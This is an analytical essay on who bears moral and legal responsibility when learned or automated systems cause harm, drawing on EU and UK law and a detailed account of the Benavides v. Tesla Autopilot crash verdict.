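The first step is plausible for moral blame, where Porter and colleagues also require knowledge and control, but it is false for much of the law. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every care in making it, and an employer can owe compensation for an employee's negligence. Matthias included legal liability in his conclusion, so his argument about legal liability fails wherever a legislature has chosen liability without fault.

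Whether people can be blamed for an accident depends first on how much they must have known beforehand. If a detector gives a sustained wrong position on 1 approach in 1,000, its makers cannot predict which approach will be affected next, but they can tell an airline roughly how many such errors to expect in a year. A maker who knows that figure and sells the detector without a monitor has foreseen the kind of accident that follows. Testing therefore increases makers' responsibility as well as their confidence, but makers who decline to test cannot plead ignorance if a careful company would have tested.

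The second step was about machines that keep learning in service. EASA does not yet accept this, so an approved runway detector would keep the parameters its developers had tested. It could still produce an output they did not expect on a new image, and Matthias is right that nobody chose that output. But people had knowledge and control when they decided to put the detector in the aircraft, stated its operating conditions, chose one monitor over another, and kept flying after the first reports of trouble.

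The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises alone. A wrong position causes harm only if it gets past the monitor, the guard and the crew, and people designed or trained each of those. A reply based on those people's choices closes most of the gap for safety-critical systems, where a safety case records who made them. The reply is weaker for a learned component that somebody downloads and uses without such a record.

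Knowledge about a system can be divided so that no single actor has enough of it. For example, a supplier may know that its network needs a camera at a certain height, while the carmaker knows only where it mounts the camera, and neither may have had a clear duty to ask the other. Porter and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "problem of many hands". A company can prevent it by making someone responsible for each assumption in advance, but a court can't easily repair it afterwards.

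The other difficulty is that an accident can happen even when everybody has acted well. If a regulator accepts a risk of one accident in 10 million approaches and the landing system meets that figure, an accident will eventually happen, and there may be nobody to blame. Somebody still has to explain why the risk was acceptable, compensate the victims and check whether the figure was right. The people who accepted the risk can do all of this even if they didn't predict the image that led to the accident.

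### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite mistake is to assign too much responsibility to one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

The order of events encourages this. When a crew is the last protection, the errors it stops never become accidents, so every accident report describes an error the crew missed, even if it catches 99 of every 100 that reach it. An investigator who looks only at the last few seconds will therefore always find a human failure, however badly the rest of the system performed.

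For such blame to be fair, Porter and colleagues' conditions require that the operator's duty was achievable and that the operator could have acted differently and could understand the situation. A duty to catch a wrong runway position in thick cloud isn't achievable, because the crew can't see the runway. A duty to take over instantly from an automated car often isn't achievable either. In the Uber crash, Vasquez could have watched the road, so she deserved some blame, but that did not reduce the blame due to the managers who had removed the second operator.

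In medicine, the legal version is called a *liability sink*. Porter and colleagues describe a clinician who acts as the final safeguard after many decisions about design and purchasing. If the clinician follows wrong advice from an AI tool, the patient may find it easiest to sue the clinician, who then risks absorbing all the liability. Encouraging clinicians to defer to AI makes this more likely. The earlier experiment with biased models showed that clinicians can also be a weak safeguard against bad advice.

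One proposal is to restrict hospitals to tools that present information without recommending a treatment until product liability law changes. This would make the clinician's decision more independent, but it would also rule out tools like the ventilator network, whose output is in effect a recommendation, even where they predict better than the alternatives. Making the tool's maker share liability for wrong advice addresses the problem more directly and lets hospitals use tools that work.

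Shared liability doesn't help if companies use the operator's role to avoid it. Porter and colleagues warn that powerful organisations can also use the AI's complexity to avoid responsibility, by talking as if moral duties had passed to the machine. A machine can't hold such duties, so talking this way leaves them with nobody.

### How European and British law divide the duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between a *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it professionally. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and monitor it after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system, and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. A component supplier must agree in writing with the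 provider on what information and technical access to supply, though most free and open-source components are exempt.

A company that was not originally the provider becomes one if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If a company adapted a general-purpose model to advise hospitals on ventilators, it would probably take on the provider's duties, even if the original supplier had not intended that use.

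Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The duties largely do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws, so the makers of a runway detector would deal with EASA's rules. The EU has to add the Act's main requirements to those laws over time.

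The new EU Product Liability Directive matters more to somebody who has already been hurt. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 continues to cover earlier ones. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Several of its rules bear on learned components:

- Software counts as a product, including an AI system that customers use over the internet.
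- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made that product defective. The victim can claim the full amount from either.
- A component maker escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the larger product's maker's instructions.
- A manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise after sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required.
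- A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible claim. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. This helps a patient who cannot explain what happened inside a neural network. The defendant can rebut the presumption, which gives makers a reason to keep evidence about their networks. The directive leaves fault-based claims to national law, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on such claims in 2025. An airline's liability to its passengers comes mainly from an international treaty, the Montreal Convention.

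Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. Before a car can legally drive itself, an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge*, who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals that person to take over, it must allow enough time and cope safely if nobody responds. A journey with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime.

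This arrangement prevents much of the moral crumple zone, because the human's duty begins only after a warning and time to react. It depends on a clear distinction between cars that drive themselves and cars that only assist the driver, and it gives no immunity to drivers using assistance systems. The authorisation scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026. An earlier Act, from 2018, lets victims claim compensation first from the insurer of a car that was driving itself, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault.

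### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

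Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a distance from the car ahead, with steering that kept the car in its lane. It was a Level 2 system in the car industry's classification, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the facts the two sides agreed on before trial. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. According to the log times, a message that the cruise control would not brake appeared on the display 66 seconds before the crash.

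The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut down with a visual alert and recorded no reason. At 62 mph, the car travels about 46 metres in that time. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have had roughly 4 metres left to brake.

McGee's own failure was obvious. He told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later accepted that driving safely was his job. An attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at McGee's speed. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

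The case against Tesla was about what the company had allowed before those seconds. According to its manual, the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but McGee could use it on a two-lane rural road. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot after he ignored its warnings. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then into Drive. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had neither trained him nor significantly restricted his access.

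Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause that mattered. It pointed out that at Level 2 the driver decides where to use the system, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The victims' experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. This is the weakest part of the case against Tesla, since the restriction could have prevented the crash only by making McGee pay more attention.

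District Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the main claims go to a jury. Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial cause of the harm, but it need not be the only cause or the largest. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent and that Tesla's failure to restrict it had added to the danger. She dismissed a claim of faulty manufacture. She also dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misdescribed the car, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders harmed as a result of a misleading description may therefore have no claim for the description itself.

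In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had settled separately with the victims. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

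The percentages affect how much victims can recover from each party. If $42.6 million is 33 per cent of the compensation, the whole loss came to about $129 million, and Tesla owed none of McGee's share. Under the new European directive, a third party's fault does not reduce a maker's liability to a bystander, so if a European court found the same defect and the same loss, the maker would owe the victims the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. Marquette University Law School notes that if McGee had been the injured person, most American states would have awarded him nothing because he was mostly to blame.

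In February 2026 Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief supporting Tesla from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. If the court upholds liability, they want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

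The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (a business federation) and three other groups defend Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that buyers in 2019 did not expect: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They say no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. They also argue that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from adding safety technology at all.

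The argument is strong on automatic braking, because needless braking can be dangerous and nobody identified a 2019 car that would have stopped. It is much weaker on limiting use to suitable roads. The victims' experts testified that General Motors already limited Super Cruise in this way and that Tesla had the technology to do the same. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal crash in 2016. Bloom relied on that recommendation when she allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. A Florida state court had refused to allow them in a similar case earlier in 2025, but in her view that court had less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

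The verdict does not establish that every carmaker must enforce its operating conditions. Jurors could choose among several theories of defect, and the appeals court may reject some or all of them.

### What a stated limit can excuse

Tesla's defence raises the question, for every safety case, of whether a maker's accountability ends at the boundary of the system it describes. The maker chooses that boundary and the operating conditions. If these automatically limited its accountability, a company could reduce its responsibility by describing a smaller system or writing a stricter manual, without changing the product.

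Courts and legislatures mostly reject this. Under Florida law, courts judge a product by its intended use and other uses the maker could reasonably foresee, and the European directive also takes foreseeable use into account. Once Tesla's records showed drivers using Autopilot on rural roads, that use was foreseeable regardless of the manual. The stated condition may even have counted against Tesla, because it showed that the company knew where the system was likely to perform poorly.

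There is a good argument against making manufacturers liable for every misuse. They would gain little by stating honest limits, and the next victim could use any weakness the manual admits as evidence against them. Florida law accepts part of this argument and does not make manufacturers liable for all accidents. A stated limit should carry more weight when users can tell that they have crossed it, when they have a real choice, and when the manufacturer could not have enforced it cheaply. A limit on road type fails the last test if the car already has a map and a GPS receiver. A ban on towing with a damaged hitch might pass all three, since the driver can inspect the hitch but the car cannot detect the damage.

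Limits that one company sets for another should carry more weight, because engineers can check them. If the supplier of a runway detector states that it needs a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an aircraft maker installs a different one, most of the responsibility moves to the aircraft maker. The European directive's defence for component makers has a similar effect. But a supplier that noticed the wrong camera in the plans also knew of the problem, and in Porter and colleagues' scheme it can have a moral duty to warn even without a contractual one. Companies can also agree among themselves who will finally pay, but under the directive such an agreement cannot reduce what they owe the victim.

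A safety case therefore needs to name who takes over responsibility for each exclusion. Paul and colleagues' assumption that somebody else has verified the image preparation is reasonable if another company has accepted the task in writing, knows the required accuracy and has the means to achieve it. If no one has accepted it, the company that integrates the parts should answer for the omission, because only that company can compare all the boundaries and find the gaps between them.

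### Records that settle who failed

To divide fault, a court or investigator has to reconstruct the machine's behaviour and the human decisions behind it. The facts in *Benavides* show which records that takes:

| Question | Records needed | In *Benavides* |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system inside its stated conditions? | Place, speed and weather, and the limits then in force | Autopilot was on, on a rural road outside the manual's limits |
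| What did the component detect? | Sensor data, software version and outputs | Stop sign, edge of the road, parked car and pedestrian |
| Which protections acted? | Alarms and braking commands, with times and reasons | No audible warning, no emergency braking |
| What did the operator see and do? | Displays, control inputs and signs of attention | A message about braking, pressure on the accelerator, earlier strikeouts |
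| Who had accepted the risk? | Safety case, hazard reports and records of decisions | The NTSB's recommendation and Tesla's later choices |

Small differences in these records can reverse a conclusion. Autopilot stayed engaged as long as the driver pressed the accelerator no more than 20 per cent of the way, and McGee had stayed within that limit. In another crash, a Model 3 hit a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the pedal all the way down. Without a record of the pedal's position, the two drivers could have given the same account.

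The record in *Benavides* did not establish why emergency braking failed to act. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had switched it off. The victims' expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or the braking system had failed independently. A log that shows only that the brakes did not act cannot settle this. Each protective function should record whether it was available, whether it detected a reason to act and what prevented it from acting. Designers have to decide what to record in advance, because no explanation method can recover a reason that the software never stored.

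Even when a car records crash data, victims can struggle to get it. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla told the victims' side it did not have important crash data. A hacker working for the victims then extracted the data from a chip in the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Whatever the reason for the mistake, the company facing the claim controlled the main evidence about its own product. A European court could now order disclosure in such a case and presume a defect if the company refused. The new UN driving rules require cars to store safety data for the authorities, but this requirement does not by itself give victims access.

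Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers and deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Claims can come much later. Benavides's family filed theirs on 22 April 2021, almost two years after the crash, and the European directive generally gives victims three years from the time they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company that deletes its logs after six months could have none left when someone sues. It should therefore keep everything about a crash or serious near miss from the day it happens until claims are no longer possible.

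Storage is not a serious obstacle for a landing system. At 2.5 gigabytes of images per approach, 100 aircraft each making four landings a day would produce about 180 terabytes in six months. The airline could then delete everything except the approaches with an alarm, a go-around or a complaint, and a random sample to show normal operation.

Vehicle logs usually cover only the last and most visible decisions. The data from McGee's car could show where he was and how hard he pressed the accelerator. The jury needed evidence about decisions inside Tesla to find out why he could still use Autopilot there three years after the fatal crash that prompted the NTSB's recommendation.
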